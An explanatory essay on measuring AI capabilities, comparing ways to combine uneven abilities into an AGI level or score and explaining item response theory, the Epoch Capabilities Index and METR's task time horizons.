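Mollick expects progress to be uneven and to come in sudden jumps, because companies concentrate on whichever weakness is holding a product back. Mathematics used to be a well-known weakness of language models and is now a strength. Similarly, models had to build slides by writing code for years, but better image generation now lets them produce a whole slide as one picture.

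A system's weaknesses may also stop mattering while its abilities are still uneven. A model with z-scores of −1 and 1 has the same jaggedness index as one with scores of 1 and 3, but the second is better than the average person at both tasks. Mollick discusses a popular drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which the AI frontier stays jagged as it grows past everything people can do.

Mollick objects that even a small remaining gap in an AI's abilities can keep a person in the process. In one study he describes, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews (detailed summaries of medical evidence) in two days, which they estimated would normally take about 12 work-years. The AI was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a person still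 had to deal with them.

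## Combining many abilities into one level

Combining many abilities into a single level requires an aggregation rule, and reasonable rules can give results two levels apart. Suppose an AI system is tested on ten abilities and outperforms these percentages of skilled adults: 99, 99, 99, 95, 95, 92, 90, 60, 40 and 20. By Google DeepMind's cut points, it is Exceptional at three abilities, Expert at four, Competent at one and Emerging at two (assuming it at least matches an unskilled person on those two).

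| Rule for the overall level | What the rule finds | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level reached on more than half of the abilities | Seven are at 90 or above | Expert |
| Highest level reached on at least 80% | Eight are at 50 or above | Competent |
| Highest level reached on at least 90% | Only eight are at 50 or above | Emerging |
| Highest level reached on all of them | The lowest is 20 | Emerging |
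| Median percentile | 93.5 | Expert |
| Average percentile | 78.9 | Competent |

Morris and colleagues rate systems by their performance on "most" tasks. They mention a 90% requirement as an example but don't adopt it. This system would be an Expert AGI under the "most" rule and an Emerging AGI under the 90% rule.

The average of 78.9 is the hardest of these results to interpret, because it isn't the percentage of people the system outperforms overall. To find that percentage, testers would need to give one group of people all ten tests and compare the system's average score with theirs. If scores on every test follow a normal curve, the system is on average 1.21 standard deviations above the mean, which would be the 89th percentile on a single test. But people's averages vary less than their scores on any one test, because their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. If the correlation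 between any two tests is 0.5, the system's average is higher than that of about 95% of people, which would make it Expert.

Averaging percentiles also hides progress at the top. If one of the 99s became 99.9, the average percentile would rise by less than a tenth of a point. The average in standard deviations would rise from 1.21 to 1.29, which is just above the 90th percentile of a normal curve.

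### When one system is simply better

Some comparisons don't depend on the rule used to combine abilities. If one system is at least as good as another on every ability and better on at least one, no sensible rule ranks it lower. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

Even with only two abilities, percentiles alone may not settle which of two systems is better. Suppose a specialist is at the 99th percentile on reasoning and the 40th on memory, while an all-rounder is at the 70th on both. With equal weights, the all-rounder has the higher average percentile, 70 to 69.5, but the specialist is ahead if reasoning counts for 51% or more. Averaging in standard deviations with equal weights also puts the specialist ahead, 1.04 to 0.52. If the weaker ability sets the level, the all-rounder is ahead. Which system is better depends on how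 much memory matters for the purpose.

One system is less likely to lead on every ability when there are more abilities to compare. If two systems had random, unrelated scores on ten abilities, one would beat the other on all ten only once in 512 comparisons. Real models are easier to rank because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found on eight benchmarks.

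Even so, a tiny difference on one benchmark can leave two models unranked. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the scores of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on every one. It also beat GPT-5.1 on 16 of them, but lost on a coding test, 76.2% to 76.3%. Applied strictly, the partial order ranks neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.1 above the other, although the 0.1-point difference could easily be chance. Anyone using the partial order therefore has to decide how small a difference to treat as a tie.

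A single level also discards most of the information in a system's profile. Ten abilities at six levels each allow 6^10, or 60,466,176, different profiles, but the ladder has only six labels for them. If the weakest ability sets the overall level, exactly one profile gets the top label and 50.7 million get the bottom one. If a system must reach a level on more than half of the abilities to receive it, 147,426 profiles get the top label. Listing how many abilities are at each level, as Morris and colleagues suggest for model cards, would distinguish 3,003 cases but wouldn't show which abilities are weak.

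How much this loss of detail matters depends on the decision. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that a report should keep the detail needed to support later claims, because an aggregate can hide important differences. For example, a buyer choosing a system to transcribe interviews can't work out its hearing score from its overall level.

### An AGI score from human intelligence tests

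*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. The paper scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory through more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The adapted list has ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points.

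| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information while using it | 2 | 4 |
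| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, including vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored zero only on long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling yesterday's conversation with a user. A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks's team still listed official scores for only these two models.

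GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every line of the table, so it ranks higher whatever the weights, but the size of its lead depends on them. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% and GPT-4 21%. Aguilera Briones notes that the theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights and the aggregation rule to whoever adapts it. Some of the finer weights are hard to defend. For example, moving a mouse pointer is worth one point, the same as working out an unstated rule from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and chose equal weights to emphasise breadth.

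The test results also depend partly on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions, so different graders could give the same model different scores. Not fixing the questions lets graders use the best tests available at the time, and makes it harder for a company to train a model for one particular test.

The average reaches 100% only if every ability does, so it works like a minimum rule for deciding whether a system is an AGI. Below 100%, the two rules differ. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ability profile along with the score.

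The problem matters more for forecasts that use a threshold below 100%. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model with full marks on nine abilities could pass that threshold with little more than half marks on memory storage.

The score also doesn't measure how much work remains. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps, but they think memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. If they are right, the 10 points for memory storage could take longer to gain than the other 33 points GPT-5 lacks.

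### Averages that give more weight to weaknesses

Fourati objects to the plain average because it lets strong abilities hide missing ones. He replaces it with the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p moves the result towards the weakest score. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of all n scores) replaces it. The table shows the effect on an invented system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, and on the two GPT models. A system that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 in every row.

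| p | Kind of mean | Scores of 90 and 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | Between arithmetic and geometric | 40 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | Between geometric and harmonic | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati uses 58% as GPT-5's starting score, one point above the figure in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. He finds the strict means too harsh to use alone and the arithmetic mean too generous, so he averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would get about 38% by this method, compared with an arithmetic mean of 90%.

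The low results depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, however good the system was at everything else. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's 16% comes from counting its memory score as a millionth of full marks, and counting it as 1% would give about 39%. No memory test is precise enough to justify choosing between those two figures.

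Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 whose memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% while everything else stays the same. The arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. He suggests that modest improvements to the weakest abilities can raise the overall score disproportionately. But an easier test could have much the same effect. If a few simpler questions had given GPT-5 a memory score of 10%, its geometric mean would have been about 50% without any change to the model. Geometric and harmonic means need a true zero, meaning a complete absence of the ability, whereas zero on a test means only that the system failed those particular questions.

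The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. On Fourati's 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8 to 16.8). Two tests cause the reversal. On one of them, which covers understanding computer screens, Claude scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%, a real weakness for a model that has to operate software.

The other test affects the harmonic mean even more, although the two models did almost equally badly on it. GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% on this set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Claude scored 1.6%. Raising GPT-5.1's score to 1.6% would lift its harmonic mean from 10.8 to 14.2, whereas matching Claude on the screen test would lift it only to 12.9. Yet GPT-5.1 scored 94% on another mathematics test, and most people would probably fail the harder one. A model's lowest score may therefore reflect the difficulty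 of the test rather than the model's weakest ability. Comparing each score with a human baseline before combining them would reduce this problem.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. His measure gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer to those results than the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle set depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. A different benchmark could have matched the arithmetic mean just as well.

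### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The disagreement over averages is mostly about whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Sometimes it clearly can. For example, a model that multiplies badly but has a calculator will get the right total on an invoice. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, but they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

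A combined score can be absurdly low if strengths aren't allowed to make up for weaknesses. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and none in the fifth, culture (current affairs and popular culture). Its average is 80%, but Fourati's geometric mean is 6.3%. A historian who knew plenty of science but couldn't name any film stars would still have far more than 6% of an educated adult's general knowledge.

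Long-term memory is a much better case against letting strong abilities compensate for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to work around a missing ability. For example, a model with a large context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can reread an entire codebase and appear to remember the project. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. Search tools can similarly reduce invented facts, but they don't give a model a lasting memory of its own work.

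A harness could save notes and give them back to the model the next day. That might be enough for a help desk, where the notes record each customer's previous complaints. Notes are a poorer substitute for what a trainee surgeon or negotiator learns from months of corrections, because much of that is hard to write down. A workaround should therefore count only if it still works on tasks as long and difficult as the actual job.

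Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the underlying abilities, so they prefer tests that a system can't pass through such workarounds. Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities rather than processes supports allowing workarounds, since one that reliably does the job is a capability. The AGI score awkwardly mixes the two views. Each test is meant to prevent compensation, but adding up the points allows it between abilities.

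Fourati also cites research showing that limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back people's reasoning. AI systems may not depend on these abilities in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but only 3 points out of 10 for speed and none for memory storage, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. Human psychology is a useful source of abilities to test, but it can't establish which of them an AI system needs.

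### When to use an average or a minimum

An average is appropriate when the tasks are separate and a success on each is worth the same. Suppose 80% of the requests to a help desk are about passwords and 20% are about refunds. A system that resolves 95% of the password requests and half of the refund requests will resolve 86% overall. This average has a clear meaning because it combines success rates, not percentiles, and weights them by the actual workload. It would be a poor guide if one wrong refund could cost as much as a thousand unresolved password requests.

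When a job needs several abilities together, multiplying their scores is usually better than averaging them. Suppose a job has five steps, and a single failure ruins the result. A system that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish the job about 59% of the time, if failures are independent and nobody corrects them. A system that always succeeds at four steps but only 55% of the time at the fifth will finish 55% of jobs, even though its average is 91%. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as these completion rates, which is the best argument for using it. But this argument applies only to success rates on steps that the job requires, and Fourati's ten general abilities don't meet that condition.

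A minimum rule is right when each ability has to meet a standard and extra skill elsewhere can't make up for a shortfall. A pilot who navigates superbly but can't land can't fly safely. Reynolds likewise rejects letting strengths offset weaknesses where the intended use has a bottleneck or a red line. The rule also suits claims about every ability, such as Burnell and colleagues' profile of a system that is above the human median on all ten of their faculties.

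That profile describes someone much better than the typical person. If the ten scores follow normal curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all of them. On average, a person's weakest ability would be about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, around the 14th percentile. The weakest ability of the invented system at the start of this section is at the 20th percentile, which isn't unusually low by this standard. A minimum rule that labels the system "Emerging" would give most people the same label or a lower one. To judge whether a system's weakest ability is worse than a person's, testers should compare it with people's weakest abilities, not with the median on each test.

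A minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a system's true score is 60 on all ten abilities, and each test has a typical error of 5 points. Its lowest measured score will average about 52, and testing more abilities will lower it further. Fourati objects that the minimum changes only when the weakest ability improves, so a developer could double a model's other nine scores without changing its level.

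Many exams combine the two rules by requiring a good average and a minimum mark in certain subjects. An AI ladder could do the same, setting minimum scores only for abilities essential to the system's intended work. If the invented system's score of 20 is for musical judgement, a law firm can ignore it and average the scores for the abilities its work requires. If the 20 is for learning from corrections, the firm would have good reason to reject the system for long cases, whatever its average.

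## Item response theory and scores on a continuous scale

A percentage score depends on both the test taker's ability and the test's difficulty, which is how GPT-5.1 could get 94% on one mathematics test and 1% on another. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together and put both on one continuous scale.

Psychologists developed IRT to compare students who had taken different exams. AI researchers have a similar problem. Developers move to harder benchmarks once models get close to full marks, so an old model and a new one may never have taken the same test. *AI Measurement Science*, a text from Stanford University, draws on psychology because a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds or where it will fail.

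### From odds to a curve

The usual IRT formula starts from odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success gives odds of 1, and an 80% chance gives odds of 4. Odds grow without limit as the chance of success approaches 100%.

The formula assumes that each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by the same factor. If the test taker's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is b, then

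odds of success = e^(a(θ − b))

Here e is about 2.718, and a is the question's discrimination, which determines how quickly the odds rise with ability. To turn odds back into a chance, one divides them by themselves plus one, so odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%. Doing this to the formula gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Psychologists call it the two-parameter model because each question has two numbers, a and b. When ability equals difficulty, the odds of success are 1, or a 50% chance. When ability is one unit above difficulty and a is 1, the odds are 2.718, or a 73% chance.

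| Ability minus difficulty | Chance if a = 0.5 | Chance if a = 1 | Chance if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

IRT is in effect a cumulative scale that allows for chance. If the discrimination parameter a were extremely large, the curve would become a step. Everyone whose ability was above the question's difficulty would pass, everyone below it would fail, and the results would form Guttman's stepped pattern.

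### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Researchers can't observe θ or b directly, so they look for the values that make the actual answers most probable. Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, with a = 1 for each, and a system gets only the hardest one wrong. If its ability were 0, the probability of that result would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or about 0.27. For an ability of 1 it would be 0.32, and for an ability of 2 it would be 0.23. The probability is highest at an ability of about 0.8, so that is the best estimate.

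Usually the difficulties are unknown too, so a computer estimates everything from one table of right and wrong answers. It can start from rough guesses, adjust the abilities to fit the difficulties, then adjust the difficulties to fit the abilities, and repeat until the numbers settle. Here is the result for four invented systems and four questions, again with a = 1 throughout:

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Estimated ability |
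|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | −1.3 |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| C | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0 |
| D | wrong | right | right | right | 1.3 |
| Estimated difficulty | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | |

With these values, each system's expected number of correct answers equals its actual number. System A, for example, has chances of 50%, 21%, 21% and 7%, which add up to about one. Four answers are far too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of B's ability is about 1.1, nearly as large as the gap between B and D.

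System D missed the easiest question. The formula gives it a 93% chance of answering that question correctly, so the miss counts as bad luck. That is usually the right conclusion about a person, but an AI system with uneven abilities might get the question wrong every time.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Multiplying them all by 10 also leaves the predictions unchanged if every a is divided by 10. Fahrenheit and Celsius likewise differ only in their zero and unit, so IRT scores seem to form an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

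Whether a system's progress looks steady or exponential depends on a convention about the scale. Replacing every θ with Θ = e^θ and every b with B = e^b turns the formula into Θ^a / (Θ^a + B^a). This version predicts exactly the same answers, so the answers can't be used to tell which scale is right. But a system whose θ rises by 1 every year improves steadily on the original scale and exponentially on the new one, where its score is multiplied by about 2.7 each year.

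Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI researchers have no good y-axis, partly because they lack a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Without such a scale, they can't establish whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. IRT makes better predictions than a raw average, but it doesn't solve this problem.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

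expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which does the job of discrimination. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
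| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty more sharply, while WeirdML can distinguish between models over a wider range.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place the rest on the same scale. For example, suppose every slope is 1, and model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. The hard benchmark is then one unit more difficult. Model Y has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its ability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above the easy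 one's. The formula predicts that Y would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its position on the scale. Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each model. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

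| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 149.0 | 145.8 to 155.0 |

Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models that don't reason step by step improved by only 6 points a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, close to the trend for the highest score.

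A continuous score can show a change of pace that a ladder with five or six levels would miss. Ho and colleagues estimate that the pace of frontier progress almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. They treat this kind of result as a reason to investigate further. When they simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

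### What a 15-point gain means

A gain of 15 ECI points is about one year of progress at the frontier. It is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and almost twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points.

Converting points into months is only approximate. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by four months, and by an average of 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The two estimates can differ because new models arrive in jumps and the pace in 2026 may not match the average since 2024.

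How much a gain on the continuous scale raises a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. On WeirdML, a 15-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 3.3, which would take a model from 50% to 77%. On ARC-AGI, the same gain multiplies the odds by about 23, which would take a model from 50% to 96%. If a model already scored 99% on a benchmark, its score would barely change.

Percentage differences between ECI scores don't show how much more capable one model is than another, because they depend on the scores Epoch AI chose for its two reference models. An increase from 150 to 165 is 10%, but if Epoch AI had set the reference models at 30 and 50, the same gain would have been from 50 to 65, or 30%. The ECI also doesn't compare models with people, although its numbers look like IQ scores, where 15 points is one standard deviation.

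A high ECI doesn't prove that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

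### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has the same form, with the length of a task in skilled-human working time as its difficulty. Kwa and colleagues estimate a model's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, by fitting a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. In IRT terms, log₂ h is the ability and log₂ t is the difficulty. Because the logarithms are base 2, each unit is one doubling of task length.

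METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take, either timed or estimated, so unlike in the ECI, testing another AI model doesn't change it. METR also fits a slope for each AI model, whereas the ECI fits one for each benchmark. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the choice of task length by observing that AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

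Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, METR's January 2026 figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, chosen purely for illustration. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The task must be 1.386/0.6, or 2.31, doublings shorter than 60 minutes, which makes the 80% horizon about 12 minutes. On a four-hour task, two doublings longer than the 50% horizon, the model would succeed 23% of the time. A 99% success rate would require tasks of about 18 seconds, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can be relied on for one-hour tasks.

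Horizons at high success rates depend heavily on the choice of curve, and the logistic curve is not the only plausible one. If the model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, not the 12 minutes that the logistic curve gives.

Changing the tasks or the analysis can also change a model's measured horizon. In episode *47* of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, METR's David Rein discusses a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update that January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in the regularization, a penalty that keeps estimates from becoming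 extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models.

Regularization matters most for the best models because they fail so few tasks. If a model completed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite, and any finite figure would come from the assumptions. The best models are close to that point on METR's tasks. METR's February 2026 progress report describes even the expanded task set as "now nearly saturated". In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The figure is a lower bound, so it can't be used to rank models above 16 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*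 that capabilities relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

One way around this is to predict horizons from other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of METR's horizons on about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for predictions from a single benchmark. But it is useful for the newest models only if the relationship also holds for tasks on which nobody has tested it yet.

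In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects to extrapolating METR's horizons with ECI scores. He cites figures from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks over messy ones, because a computer has to be able to mark each task as a success or a failure. We can't tell from his comparison how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the way people choose and check their work, but it is a good reason not to read a horizon as a forecast about jobs.

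### How much one ability explains

Both the ECI and the time horizon rate each model on a single ability. If one ability lay behind all the results, models that did well on one benchmark would do well on the others, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, were almost as closely correlated (0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

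Factor analysis and the closely related principal component analysis estimate how many underlying quantities are needed to account for such correlations. If every pair of the 17 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would account for about 75% of the total variance in standardised scores. In collections of tests given to people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%.

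Published analyses differ on whether one factor is enough to explain models' scores. Ilić (2023) studied 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and found a general factor that explained 85% of the variance. Burnell et al. (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that aren't diverse enough. A leaderboard without image tasks, for example, can't reveal a separate factor for vision.

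Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* compares the components in real benchmark scores with those in random data of the same size. One component was far larger than chance would produce, and a second was borderline. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, but bad at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often have this profile.

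Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their predictions from a single capability number. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which combines text and images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number explained 81% of the variation on average.

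The time span of the data inflates these figures. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two skills are uncorrelated among models from the same year, and each has a standard deviation of 1 within that year. If the average on both skills rises by 2 a year, a sample of models from four successive years will show a correlation of 0.83 between them. The general factor in AI benchmarks therefore partly reflects when each model came out. A company choosing between this month's models needs the correlations among those models, which may be much weaker.

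### A common factor among jagged models

A strong common factor doesn't mean that models have smooth abilities compared with people. Here are three invented models, with scores in standard deviations from the human average and the jaggedness index (half the gap between the two scores):

| Model | Mathematics | Vision | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 1.5 | −2 | 1.75 |
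| Newest | 3 | −1 | 2.0 |

Mathematics and vision scores are perfectly correlated across the three models, so a single factor explains all the variance. Yet every model is far better at mathematics than at vision by human standards, and the gap is growing.

Both are possible because a correlation ignores the average score on each test. Factor analysis measures whether the models that are better at mathematics are also better at vision, not whether models as a group are worse at vision than people are. Similarly, IRT assigns a high difficulty to a vision test that every model does badly on, even if people find it easy. A model's ECI can therefore predict its benchmark scores well without showing that a child could do some of the tasks the model fails.

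### How the estimates go wrong

In theory, a question's estimated difficulty shouldn't depend on who takes the test, but this is true only if the formula fits everyone. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predict, so adding ten more Claude models to the data would lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty relative to GeoBench's, even though neither benchmark had changed. Romero and colleagues consider a population of AI models a very volatile reference because its members change so quickly.

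New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When almost every model scores close to zero, the results fit a very high difficulty about as well as a moderately high one. Ho and colleagues think they probably somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Contamination, in which test answers end up in a model's training data, can also distort other models' scores. Suppose model X in the earlier two-benchmark example had been trained on some of the easy benchmark's answers and scored 73% on it instead of 50%. X would then appear one unit above the easy benchmark. Since X still scores 27% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark would appear two units above the easy one instead of one. Model Y's position would rise from two units to three, although Y was never trained on the leaked answers.

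Saturated tests make estimates less precise. The information a question provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when P, the chance of success, is 50%. At 95% it is about a fifth as much, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score about 95%, and its disagreements with the key will count as a lack of ability.

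Some questions also work differently for people and machines, which psychologists call differential item functioning. Suppose 95% of people can tell how many times two lines cross and 10% can answer a doctoral-level science question, while a model gets half of each kind right. With a = 1, the difficulties of the two kinds are about 5.1 units apart based on the human results, but equal based on the model's. A single IRT scale fitted to both groups using such questions would therefore describe neither group well. Romero and colleagues argue, however, that human and AI errors do correlate once researchers find a good measure of difficulty, citing results on addition and anagrams. Those are narrow tasks, where it is fairly clear what makes one problem harder than another.

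Because the ECI uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and would prefer to use individual answers, but many benchmarks don't publish them. The choice of benchmarks therefore sets hidden weights, similar to the explicit weights in an AGI score.

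### Estimating several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each system more than one ability. With two, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

If θ₁ is coding ability and θ₂ is vision ability, a₁ and a₂ measure how much a question depends on each, and d reflects its overall difficulty. A benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would have a large a₁ and a small a₂. Claude models could then be strong at one ability and weak at the other without making the formula's predictions less accurate.

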